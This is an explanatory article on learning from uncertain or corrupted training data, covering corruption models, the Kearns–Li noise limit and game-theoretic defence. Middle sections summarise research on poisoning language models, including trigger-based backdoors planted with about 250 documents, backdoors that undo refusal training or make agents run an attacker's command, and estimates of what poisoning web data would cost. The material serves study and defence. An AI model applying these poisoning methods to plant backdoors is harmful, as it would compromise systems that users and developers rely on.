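# Robust learning from uncertain or corrupted datasets, and how it differs from game-theoretic defence

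## What goes wrong when training data are uncertain or corrupted

Robust learning is the study of algorithms that still learn acceptably well when part of their data is wrong. The errors may come from an imprecise instrument, a careless annotator or a person who wants the system to fail. Statisticians began studying the problem in the 1960s, and computer scientists took it up in the 1980s. More recent research treats it as a contest between a designer and an attacker, each with their own aims and costs, and uses game theory to work out the defence.

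### Ordinary training and one bad value

Consider a spam filter. Its training set is a collection of past emails, each with a label, "spam" or "legitimate". A linear classifier, one of the simplest models for the job, gives every word a numerical weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message and marks the message as spam if the total exceeds a threshold. Training means choosing the weights. For that the designer needs a loss, a function that puts a number on how badly the model does on one example: close to zero for a confident correct answer, higher for a wrong one. The usual procedure picks the model with the lowest average loss over the training set. With n examples, where xᵢ is an input and yᵢ its label, it chooses the model f that minimises

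(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is the loss. Theorists call this empirical risk minimisation. It is ordinary training, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes supervised learning in the same terms in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

Minimising average loss on the training examples makes sense if they are a fair sample of the data the model will be used on. Given enough such examples, a low average loss in training implies a low average loss in use. But the average loss counts correct and incorrect examples alike, so the algorithm fits both.

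A single corrupted value can move an average by any amount, so someone who controls one entry can set the average to whatever they like. For example, the numbers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 have an average of 4 and a median (the middle value when sorted) of 4. If a clerk types 1,000 in place of the 6, the average jumps to 202.8, but the median is still 4. Replacing a different number could change the median, but it would stay between 3 and 5 however extreme the replacement. Vepakomma's *Robustness in train and test time* gives the general rule that if a fraction η of the values is arbitrary, the median still falls between the ½−η and ½+η quantiles of the genuine data. With 1% of the values corrupted, that means between the 49th and 51st percentiles.

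Computing an average is a simple case of ordinary training, because the average is the number with the lowest mean squared distance to the data. The median has the lowest mean absolute distance. Under the squared loss, a data point's pull on the answer grows with its distance from that answer. Under the absolute loss, every point pulls equally hard, so a value a million units away has no more influence than a nearby one on the same side. Linear classifiers have the same weakness as the average, because the commonly used losses keep growing as an example falls further on the wrong side of the boundary. A few extreme, mislabelled emails can therefore shift the weights that an email filter applies to everyone's mail.

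### Where the errors come from

Measurement uncertainty affects every example slightly. A thermometer accurate to within half a degree gives readings that are nearly all slightly wrong, but never by more than that margin, which the designer usually knows.

Random mistakes spoil some examples and leave the others intact. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, an early and influential paper by Kearns and Li on the theory of learning from bad data, mentions a teacher who is occasionally wrong and a communication line that sometimes fails. An annotator who clicks the wrong button one time in fifty produces fairly mild errors, since they favour no particular wrong answer. Equipment failures are also accidental, but they can do much more harm. They may be rare, but Kearns and Li point out that they can corrupt the data unpredictably and in bursts.

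Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training examples to harm the resulting model. Because an attacker chooses the errors for their effect, they can do far more damage than the same number of random errors. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) distinguish attackers who leave corrupted material on the web for data-gathering programs to find from those who can send it directly to the collector, as anyone can by emailing a spam filter's users. Both routes exist because developers now gather more data than human staff could check.

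Some people openly try to corrupt training data. In January 2026, a campaign named Poison Fountain began urging website owners to hide links to corrupted data where AI companies' crawlers would collect it. The data is program code containing logic errors and other bugs, and the campaign's stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", as Landymore reported in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (2026). It was not yet clear how many site owners would join or how easily the companies could filter out the data, so the campaign is stronger evidence of intent than of harm.

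### What the errors do

Corrupting a model's training data is different from corrupting the inputs it receives in use. Spam filters face both kinds of attack, and both can use words that are common in legitimate email. Goldblum and colleagues describe a training-time attack on SpamBayes, a filter that learns word statistics from labelled mail. The attacker sends messages full of these words, and the messages enter the training set labelled as spam. After retraining, the filter assigns the words higher spam scores and starts blocking legitimate mail. Once a filter is in use, spammers add innocent words to their advertisements to get past it. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) takes this practice as its starting point. The training-time attack leaves the filter with wrong weights, which cause errors until someone retrains it on clean data, whereas the later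 attack leaves the weights unchanged and causes an error only on the altered message.

The harm can also be broad or narrow. The SpamBayes attack lowers the filter's overall accuracy, so a designer who tests the filter on trustworthy mail has a good chance of noticing. Other attacks leave overall accuracy intact. In a targeted attack, the poisoned examples cause errors on a few inputs that the attacker picked in advance. Goldblum and colleagues cite one that changes how a speech recognition system classifies a particular person's utterance of a particular digit. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned examples train the model to misbehave whenever an input contains a trigger, which is a phrase or pattern chosen by the attacker, and to behave normally otherwise. The attacker must therefore poison the training data and later put the trigger in an input, and NIST notes that no other attack in the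 literature requires control of both. Routine accuracy tests tend to miss both targeted attacks and backdoors because a test set is unlikely to contain the chosen inputs or the trigger.

Poisoning long seemed to become harder as large language models grew. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the web text a model learns from, which soon becomes an impractical amount to write as the corpus grows. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into otherwise clean training text. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger and a run of gibberish. A successful backdoor would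 make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text elsewhere.

Adding 100 poisoned documents to the training text failed to create a backdoor that made models produce gibberish, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Gibberish is a mild form of harm, and the researchers chose it partly because it is easy to measure during training. They also poisoned the later, smaller round of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, using a backdoor that made it comply. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their proportion. In a separate experiment, with a trigger that switched the model's output from English to German, further training on clean text slowly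 weakened the backdoor.

One cheap way to get poisoned documents into a real corpus is to post comments on web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that 0.13% of attempts would survive collection and filtering, so inserting 250 poisoned documents would take about 190,000 attempts. The paper gives a range of 100,000 to a million attempts, which it considers feasible with automated commenting. These are estimates of feasibility, not a record of an attack, but they suggest that the size of the training data offers little protection.

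### Two lines of research

The earliest work on this problem was statistical and did not involve attackers. According to Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, the statistician John Tukey was apparently the first to see how badly some standard procedures react to small departures from their assumptions, which Tukey described in a 1960 paper on "contaminated" distributions. Tukey was mainly concerned with departures that were too slight to detect but had large effects, since an analyst would spot gross ones. Peter Huber and Frank Hampel built much of the mathematical theory during the 1960s. Efficient methods for data with many measurements per example arrived only in the last ten years or so, according to *Robust Statistics*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Bahng and Zhang (2026).

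In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical definition of learning from examples that assumed every example was correct. A year later, *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (Valiant, 1985) dropped that assumption and gave each example the algorithm requests a fixed probability of being wrong. The error can take any form, and may even be chosen by an adversary who has unlimited computing power and knows both the right answer and the algorithm's internal state. Valiant suspected that learning under these conditions was feasible only at very low error rates. Kearns and Li later proved results that support much of this suspicion, and also showed that simple, fast algorithms can sometimes tolerate as much error as any algorithm could.

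Another approach came from optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best choice under constraints. *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002) assumes that the designer knows only the average and spread of each class of data (formally, its mean and covariance matrix). Its method considers all distributions with those averages and spreads, and finds the linear classifier whose highest probability of error across them is as low as possible. It also gives that worst-case probability. The paper extends the method to cases where the averages and spreads are themselves uncertain.

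Game-theoretic defence began in 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues defined classification as a game between a classifier and an adversary who modifies inputs to escape detection. Their training set was clean, and the adversary modified inputs only when the classifier was in use. Later authors extended the idea to poisoning, where the adversary corrupts the training data.

Research on robust learning began before research on game-theoretic defence, by four decades if one counts from Tukey, and game-theoretic defence has not replaced it. Bahng and Zhang still list basic open questions in robust statistics, including whether anyone can train modern image-generating models with a proved resistance to corruption. *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (2024) takes a game-theoretic approach to trimming, one of the oldest robust techniques, in which the analyst discards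 extreme values. Such borrowing was once uncommon. Ravikumar, Caramanis and Sanghavi complained in *Robust Statistical Learning*, their announcement of a 2010 workshop, that the robust statistics, robust optimisation and adversarial machine learning communities rarely interacted.

### The recipe that robust methods share

These robust methods have separate histories but follow a common plan. The designer sets a limit on the corruption, for instance that at most a fraction η of the examples is wrong, or that no measurement is off by more than half a degree. Within that limit, the designer assumes nothing about who or what caused the errors, and tries to prove that the algorithm performs to a stated standard whatever the errors turn out to be. Kearns and Li defend making no such assumptions on the grounds that real faults are unpredictable, since a designer who can say roughly how often errors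 happen usually cannot say what they will look like. The designer doesn't need to know the exact error rate, only an upper bound on it.

A guarantee against the worst possible errors in 1% of the data is appealing because it covers clerical mistakes, faulty equipment and sabotage together. Bahng and Zhang show that it also covers Tukey's original concern, in which every data point is genuine but the statistician's model of the population is slightly wrong.

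Preparing for the worst case wastes effort when the errors are in fact random. Kearns and Li acknowledge that algorithms can tolerate much higher rates of random mislabelling than of malicious error. Methods that assume little about the errors also need some knowledge of the clean data. Bahng and Zhang observe that if the genuine values could follow any distribution, even 1% corruption makes their average impossible to estimate, because a cluster of far-off values might be either corruption or a real feature of the population.

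In the theory of Valiant and of Kearns and Li, the guarantee concerns the average error on clean data, and inputs that almost never occur there, such as a trigger phrase, contribute almost nothing to that average. A model could fully meet such a guarantee and still contain the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted with a corruption rate far below any limit a designer would think to set. Proofs are also scarce for the large models now in use. NIST describes many of the available defences as empirical, meaning that developers adopt them because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

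A game-theoretic defence adds a description of what the attacker gains from each mistake the model makes and loses with each alteration. The designer uses this description to predict the attack and prepare for it, and so need not guard against, for example, a spammer who rewrites an advertisement until it no longer sells anything.

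## Choosing a model of the corruption

The protection a robust method gives depends on the designer's model of the corruption, which specifies the kinds of change that may happen to the data and sets a budget for them. The designer chooses this model before the method because an algorithm that withstands one kind of error at a rate of 5% may fail against another kind at 1%. The University of Washington's *Lecture 1* (2025), from a course on robustness in machine learning, says that there is no "one-size-fits-all" notion of corruption and that the right one depends on the problem.

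Six models recur in the research. To compare them, suppose the designer of a spam filter has collected 1,000 labelled emails and sets the corruption rate, η, at 5% in the models that use one. Theorists call the cause of the errors an adversary, even when it is an accident.

### Six models and 1,000 emails

Under **random label noise**, each label flips independently with the same probability η, which must be below one half, and the messages are unchanged. About 50 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, and errors are equally likely on every type of email. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) class this as benign noise because it affects all examples in the same way. The model suits an annotator who makes mistakes at a steady rate, but not a team that disagrees about newsletters, because those errors cluster on one kind of message.

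Under **Huber contamination**, the data come from a mixture of two distributions,

(1 − η)P + ηQ,

where P is the distribution of genuine labelled emails and Q is any distribution the adversary likes. Each of the 1,000 emails has a 5% chance of coming from Q. The adversary might make Q a single newsletter, always labelled as spam, but must settle on it before anyone draws the sample and cannot take genuine emails out. This model fits a collection into which a second source has leaked, such as a faulty export from another mailbox.

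Under **malicious noise**, the emails arrive one at a time. Each is a genuine draw from P with probability 1 − η. Otherwise the adversary supplies any email it wants, knowing every earlier email but none of the later ones. The adversary fills about 50 places in the sequence, which are chosen at random. This is roughly the power of an attacker who can send messages to the collector but cannot change the emails already collected.

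Under **nasty noise**, the adversary reads all 1,000 emails and then chooses about 50 to replace. Suppose 30 of the emails are the only examples of a fake-invoice scam. The adversary can replace all 30, so the filter has no examples of the scam to learn from. Under malicious noise, the emails to be replaced are picked at random, so on average they would include only one or two of the 30. Nasty noise is the right model for an insider or an intruder who can edit the stored dataset.

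**Bounded perturbation** puts no limit on how many examples change, only on how far each one moves. If xᵢ is the true input and xᵢ′ the recorded one, then

‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ δ for every i,

where the bars denote a measure of distance and δ is the budget. Say the filter uses the share of capital letters in each message, which a program measures to within one percentage point. All 1,000 measurements could be off by a full point, in whichever directions do the most harm. The University of Washington's notes call this constrained corruption, as opposed to gross corruption, where a fraction of the data may change without limit. It suits rounding and instruments with a known tolerance.

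A **ball of distributions** describes doubt about the sample as a whole. The observed distribution P̂ gives each of the 1,000 emails a weight of 1/1,000, and the designer considers every distribution R with

d(R, P̂) ≤ r,

where d is a distance between distributions and r is the radius of the ball. A common choice for d is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. With that distance and a radius of 0.05, the adversary may take away weight equal to that of 50 emails and put it on other emails, including ones that nobody collected. Other distances also charge for how far the weight moves, so that a slight change to many emails can cost as much as a drastic change to a few. The ball is useful if the designer expects next year's mail to differ from this year's, even though nobody has tampered with anything.

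Real cases seldom match one of these exactly, and a designer can write a more specific model. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, give a convenient way to do it. (This is Gregory Valiant, not the Leslie Valiant who introduced malicious noise.) The adversary pays a price ρ(x, x′) to turn an example x into x′, and the average price over the dataset may not exceed 1:

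(1/n) Σᵢ ρ(xᵢ, xᵢ′) ≤ 1.

The model is equivalent to nasty noise when every change costs 1/η. At η = 5%, each change costs 20, so the total budget of 1,000 allows 50 changes. An infinite cost forbids a change. For example, if rewriting a message has infinite cost and flipping its label costs 20, the adversary can corrupt only labels. If deletion is the only change with a finite cost, the model describes a dataset from which someone has selectively removed examples.

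### What the adversary sees and which examples it chooses

The models can be roughly ordered by strength according to whether the adversary sees the data before choosing its corruptions and whether it chooses which examples to alter.

| Model | Does the adversary see the data first? | Does it choose which examples to alter? |
|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | No | No |
| Huber contamination | No | No |
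| Malicious noise | Only the earlier examples | No |
| Nasty noise | All of it | Yes |
| Bounded perturbation | Usually all of it | It may alter every example, slightly |
| Ball of distributions | No, if it must pick a distribution before the draw | It chooses which kinds of example become rarer or commoner |

An adaptive adversary sees the sample before corrupting it, while an oblivious one must commit beforehand. Blanc and Valiant proved that this difference gives the adaptive adversary only a limited advantage. Suppose an algorithm needs n examples and copes with an oblivious adversary. If it is run on n examples picked at random from a larger sample of m, it will do almost as well against an adaptive adversary with the same limits on how it can change the data as it did against the oblivious one.

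The method works because an adaptive adversary fits its changes to the sample as a whole, and random selection destroys most of that fit. Blanc and Valiant use coin flips to illustrate the part that survives. Suppose the data are fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and the adversary may change half of them. An adaptive adversary can check which value is more common and convert the rest, so the algorithm sees either all 0s or all 1s, with equal probability. No single oblivious plan produces that result. But an adversary who tosses a coin in advance to choose between "all 0s" and "all 1s" produces the same distribution of data without looking at the sample. Blanc and Valiant show that, after random selection, some randomised oblivious plan always produces nearly the same effect as the adaptive adversary. A randomised plan is a mixture of fixed plans, and at least one of them must do as much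 harm as the mixture.

The theorem asks for a sample of order

m = n⁴(ln d)²/γ⁴.

Here γ is the largest difference in outcome that the designer will accept, measured as a probability, and d is the number of values an example can take after corruption. If the adversary can only flip a spam label or delete an email, d is 2. If it can rewrite messages, d is the number of possible messages, though the formula uses only the logarithm of d. For n = 1,000, d = 2 and γ = 0.1, the formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁵ emails, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. This is no use to someone with 1,000 emails, so the result is better read as showing what is possible in principle.

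Blanc and Valiant also show that some growth in the sample is unavoidable. One example is estimating how many of k possible values a uniform distribution covers when an adversary deletes data. Roughly √k examples are enough against an oblivious adversary, but roughly k are needed against an adaptive one. The equivalence can fail entirely when the number of possible examples is infinite. They cite a later construction of a learning task that is solvable from a finite sample if an oblivious adversary adds the bad data, but unsolvable if an adaptive one does.

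The power to choose which examples to alter can matter much more. Blanc and colleagues compared malicious with nasty noise for efficient algorithms, whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows. If the algorithm has to work for any distribution of clean data, the two kinds of noise are practically equivalent. An efficient learner that tolerates malicious noise at rate η can be turned into one that tolerates nasty noise at the same rate, with about a 1% relative increase in error. This is because removing genuine examples amounts to changing the distribution they come from, and such a learner must already handle every distribution.

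The equivalence fails for a learner built around one known distribution. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Blanc and colleagues construct learning problems that an efficient algorithm can solve with malicious noise at rate η but not with nasty noise at a hundredth of that rate, or at any smaller fraction chosen in advance. To disguise a spam email, a malicious adversary has to add a copy labelled as legitimate, and the learner can detect the tampering because the two labels contradict each other. A nasty adversary avoids this contradiction by replacing the original. The problems in this proof are artificial, and for algorithms that ignore contradictory pairs, the gap between the tolerable noise rates is never much more than a factor of two.

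Together the two results suggest that hiding a dataset from attackers is a weak defence, because making them oblivious in principle helps little. Preventing them from editing or deleting stored examples can help a lot.

### A fraction or a count

A budget can be a fraction of the dataset or a number of examples. For 1,000 emails, a budget of 5% is the same as a budget of 50 emails. But if the collection grows to a million, the 5% budget allows 50,000 bad emails, while the fixed budget still allows only 50, or 0.005%.

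Souly and colleagues designed their poisoning experiments to find out which of the two determines whether a backdoor is created, and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to create one at every model size. They gave each model about 20 tokens of text per parameter (a token is a word or part of one), the ratio earlier research had found makes the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smallest of their four sizes, 600 million and 2 billion parameters, on half and double that amount. Across all the experiments, the training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens.

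The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model, about 22 times their share for the largest model, but had much the same effect on both. The backdoor also appeared after the models had been trained on similar numbers of poisoned documents. The researchers then resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Increasing the clean examples there from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

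A safe limit expressed as a fraction can therefore stop being safe as models grow. Suppose a developer finds that poisoning 0.001% of the 600-million-parameter model's text does nothing, and adopts that as the limit. For that model, 0.001% is about 70 documents, too few to create the backdoor. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it is about 1,550, six times as many as the attack needs. A bound on average error also fails to rule out backdoors with rare triggers. To exclude this kind of backdoor, the designer would need a guarantee that applies to individual outputs and sets its limit as a number of documents, for example that changing any 250 documents cannot alter a given answer.

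The number 250 comes from a narrow set of tests. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes, and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The researchers also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

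Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Their backdoor had to survive several rounds of clean training and then make an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. With 250 poisoned documents, it never worked in models of 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. With 2,500, it worked on at most 1.4% of test requests, even though a request counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. These figures come from single training runs. When the poison made up 0.1% of the training text, the success rate for the largest model reached 93% with the more effective of two triggers.

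*SilentCall* (2026) describes a fine-tuning backdoor that makes agents issue hidden calls to outside software. It reports that in 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, the attack never succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half of the data, and often succeeded from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the attack needed several times as many as the earlier figure of 250. A designer who models corruption by count needs a figure for the particular behaviour they fear, and nobody has measured one for most behaviours.

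Sometimes clean data even makes poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that all contained the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, written for other users, to the training data, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the rest. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all were.

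They attribute this to the contrast that the ordinary lists provide. If every list comes with the name Michael, the data doesn't show whether the German habit depends on the name or applies to lists in general. The effect still requires a minimum number of poisoned examples, and unrelated clean data does not produce it. Clarke and colleagues used small models and purpose-built datasets, so it is unclear how often this happens in practice, but neither the number nor the fraction of poisoned examples would have predicted their results.

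For damage to a model's general quality, the fraction is the better measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of language models, one on clean text and one on partly corrupted text. They then compared the two models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, on clean material. The relative increase Δ roughly followed a power law,

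Δ ≈ Cηᵃ,

where C and a depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. They prove that if the training objective varies smoothly with η, the exponent a should generally be 2, so halving the corruption would cut the damage to a quarter. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, which means a designer cannot count on that rule.

The fraction also matters for poison that pushes a model towards a particular opinion. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, poisoning 0.001% of the text raised the smallest model's preference for the answer the poison favoured by 3 percentage points. Poisoning 0.01% raised it by 9.5 points, and 0.1% by 18.6 points. A designer worried about both backdoors and general decline needs two budgets, a count for the first and a fraction for the second.

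### Setting the budget

The best evidence for a budget is usually a record of where the data came from and who could write to it. Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 emails come from a company archive that two administrators control, and that users submitted the other 300 through a "report spam" button. For the archive, random label noise at a few per cent may be realistic. But if anyone can open an account and submit unlimited reports, an attacker could have written all 300 user-submitted emails, which is 30% of the dataset. If the designer accepts at most five reports per account and believes that an attacker could run four accounts unnoticed, the budget falls to 20 emails, which can help more than any improvement to the algorithm.

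Estimates of how much web data an attacker could alter vary widely. Souly and colleagues cite research suggesting that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training dataset for language models. A survey, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), reports that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million captioned images, would cost about $60.

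The designer also has to choose a unit for measuring corruption. Anthropic points out that an attacker who is certain of getting one web page into the training data can make the page longer, so a limit on the number of pages would achieve little. It thinks access to the data, more than the number of examples, was already the main obstacle for attackers. Accounts, websites or tokens may be better units than documents.

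The designer can check the budget by auditing a random sample of the emails. If the designer rereads 100 and finds five wrong labels, the best estimate of η is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be 10%, and a cautious designer would plan for that. If the designer rereads 300 and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

Audits are far less useful against rare poison. If every document were as long as the average poisoned document in Souly and colleagues' study, 260 billion tokens would fill about 155 million documents. Someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have less than a 2% chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned documents. For a 95% chance, they would have to read nearly 1.9 million. They would also have to recognise the poison, which would be hard with data like Clarke and colleagues' lists of numbers, which contain no German words.

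Automatic filters can scan a whole dataset, but they have to catch almost every poisoned document. To reduce 10,000 poisoned documents to fewer than 250, a filter has to catch more than 97.5% of them. Hu and colleagues draw the same lesson from their own results. They recommend preferring trusted sources and checking an agent's actions before they run, since no developer can be sure that the data are clean.

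A budget that is too low voids the guarantee, and the resulting error can be severe. The trimmed mean is a simple example. In the University of Washington's version, the analyst discards the top 2η and the bottom 2η of the values. Suppose the analyst wants the average length of the 1,000 emails, typically 200 words, and sets η at 1%, which discards the 20 longest and the 20 shortest. If an attacker has inserted 50 messages of a million words each, 30 of them survive, and the average is above 31,000 words. With η at 5%, all 50 would have been discarded.

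Setting the budget too high wastes good data. At η = 20% the trimmed mean keeps only 200 of the 1,000 emails, and the bound on its error, which grows with the square root of η, is about twice as large as at 5%. A high budget can harm classifiers more, because rare genuine examples often look like corruption. A method that discards the most unusual 5% of the emails might throw out all 30 examples of the fake-invoice scam, a result that a nasty adversary would aim for. Tests on trusted mail can reveal this loss if they include the scam, but they are much less likely to reveal that the budget was too low to stop a backdoor.

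## How much corruption any learner can survive

A corruption budget is useful only if some algorithm can meet the error target within it. In the malicious noise model, an adversary replaces a randomly chosen fraction η of the examples in a dataset. Kearns and Li proved that no algorithm can guarantee meeting the error target if η exceeds a limit slightly below that target, however much data and computing power the designer has.

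### PAC learning

Leslie Valiant's 1984 definition of learning, now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, sets the standard an algorithm has to meet. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives its modern form. The inputs follow an unknown distribution and are labelled by an unknown target rule. The designer knows only that the rule belongs to some class, such as the linear classifiers. From a sample of labelled examples, the algorithm must produce a rule that disagrees with the target on less than a fraction ε of new inputs. Because a sample can be unrepresentative, the algorithm may fail with a small probability δ. The number of examples it needs may grow only polynomially as ε and δ shrink and the problem gets larger, and the algorithm counts as efficient if its running time does too. It has to succeed for every target in the class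 and every distribution of inputs. The goal is the same when the training data are corrupted, because ε still refers to errors on clean data.

### The Kearns–Li limit

The proof describes two possible targets that a learner cannot tell apart using the corrupted data. Kearns and Li drew positive and negative examples from separate sources. Diochnos uses a single stream, which is easier to follow.

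Suppose two rules, A and B, agree on every email except one newsletter, which is legitimate according to A and spam according to B. The newsletter makes up a fraction ε of uncorrupted mail. A filter has an error of at least ε, and so misses the target, if it blocks the newsletter when A is the true rule or delivers it when B is.

Whenever the adversary gets a place in the dataset, it inserts a copy of the newsletter with the wrong label. Correctly labelled copies make up a fraction (1 − η)ε of the dataset, because 1 − η of the emails are genuine and ε of those are the newsletter. Wrongly labelled copies make up a fraction η. The two are equally common when

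(1 − η)ε = η, or η = ε/(1 + ε).

At that rate, half the copies of the newsletter are labelled "spam" and half "legitimate", whichever rule is true, and the rest of the data look the same under both. Collecting more emails doesn't break the tie. Any filter the algorithm produces must label the newsletter as one or the other, so it fails under one of the two rules. At higher values of η, the adversary can keep the tie by replacing some of its corrupted emails with honest ones. The corruption rate must therefore stay below ε/(1 + ε). The argument works for any class with two rules that agree on one input and disagree on another, which covers nearly every class of interest.

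For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 genuine emails are the newsletter, and the adversary adds 50 copies with the opposite label. The corruption rate is then 50 in 1,050, or about 4.8%, which is enough to make a 5% error target impossible to guarantee. A 10% target becomes impossible to guarantee at a corruption rate of about 9.1%, and a 1% target at 0.99%. Solving the formula for ε gives the lowest error any learner can guarantee at a known corruption rate η, which is η/(1 − η), or about 5.3% when η is 5%.

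### Picking the rule that agrees most with the data

With unlimited computing time, a simple algorithm would come close to this limit by trying every rule in the class and keeping the one that disagrees with the fewest training examples. This is ordinary training with a loss of 1 for each mistake and 0 otherwise.

The true rule disagrees only with corrupted examples, which are about a fraction η of the sample, so the winning rule disagrees with no more than that. At worst, all its disagreements are with genuine examples. Genuine examples make up 1 − η of the sample, so the winning rule's error on them is at most η/(1 − η), the same figure as the Kearns–Li limit. Given enough examples, its error on new inputs will be close to its error on the genuine ones.

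Under nasty noise, the adversary picks which examples to replace. The winning rule may also be wrong about every genuine example that was replaced, which raises the error bound to 2η. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, who introduced nasty noise, proved that no algorithm can guarantee a lower error if its rule always gives the same answer to the same input (recounted in Blanc, 2026, *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*).

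"Enough examples" can be a very large number when η is close to the limit. Let Δ be the remaining margin,

Δ = ε/(1 + ε) − η.

Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues, in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, proved that any algorithm needs on the order of

ε/Δ² + d/Δ

examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of rules is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way, and for linear classifiers it roughly equals the number of features.

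For a 10% error target and a VC dimension of 1,000, the formula gives about 24,500 examples when η is 5% and about 1.2 million when η is 9%, just below the limit of 9.1%. Both figures leave out an unspecified constant factor. An earlier version of the work, *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, shows that picking the rule with the fewest disagreements needs on the order of dε/Δ² examples when the margin Δ is small compared with ε, which comes to 121 million when η is 9%. It also describes an algorithm that needs only about the minimum number of examples for one class of rules.

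### Rules that answer at random

The Kearns–Li argument assumes that the filter always treats the newsletter the same way. If the filter instead tosses a coin each time the newsletter arrives, it is wrong about the newsletter half the time under either rule. Its error in the example is 2.5%, whereas the error with a fixed answer could be 5%.

Blanc proved that this gain is available in general. Under malicious noise a randomised rule can come as close as the designer likes to an error of

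½ · η/(1 − η),

and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had already shown that nothing can do better. The tolerable corruption rate for a 5% error target rises from about 4.8% to 9.1%. Blanc's algorithm builds its rule from majority votes among up to seven rules of the original class, and it needs a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension.

| Type of corruption | Lowest guaranteed error, fixed answers | Lowest guaranteed error, random answers | With η = 5% |
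|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) | ½ · η/(1 − η) | 5.3% or 2.6% |
| Nasty noise, any distribution | 2η | 1.5η | 10% or 7.5% |
| Nasty noise, known distribution | 2η | η | 10% or 5% |

The last row applies when the designer knows how common each kind of input is. A nasty adversary who removes some emails and adds others usually distorts the mix, and the designer can measure the distortion. Blanc shows that a sample of unlabelled inputs can replace an exact description of the distribution, provided nobody has tampered with the sample.

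A spam filter that tosses a coin for each prediction may deliver a newsletter on Monday and block the same one on Tuesday, which few people would want. The designer can often avoid this by tossing the coin once for each possible input and keeping the result. This gives fixed answers with about the same error, provided no single input makes up a noticeable share of the data. The exceptions are inputs that recur often, like the newsletter in the proof. Blanc points out that a system could usually just memorise their labels, but the designer would need to get a correct label from somewhere else, because a majority vote over the corrupted copies may be tied.

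Blanc also proved that no single algorithm can be optimal both for malicious noise and for an adversary who chooses which labels to change but leaves the inputs unchanged. With fixed answers, however, picking the rule that agrees most with the data is optimal for both.

### Why computation is the real obstacle

The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of rules in the class, but the time needed to try every rule grows much faster. For example, a spam filter might block any message containing a word from a blacklist. With 20 candidate words there are about a million possible blacklists, and a computer can try them all. For a 10% error target, a 1% chance of failure and η below 2.5%, a formula in Kearns and Li's proof gives about 4,600 examples each of spam and legitimate mail. With 1,000 candidate words, the requirement rises to about 168,000 of each, which a large email provider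 could collect, but there are about 10³⁰¹ possible blacklists, too many to try.

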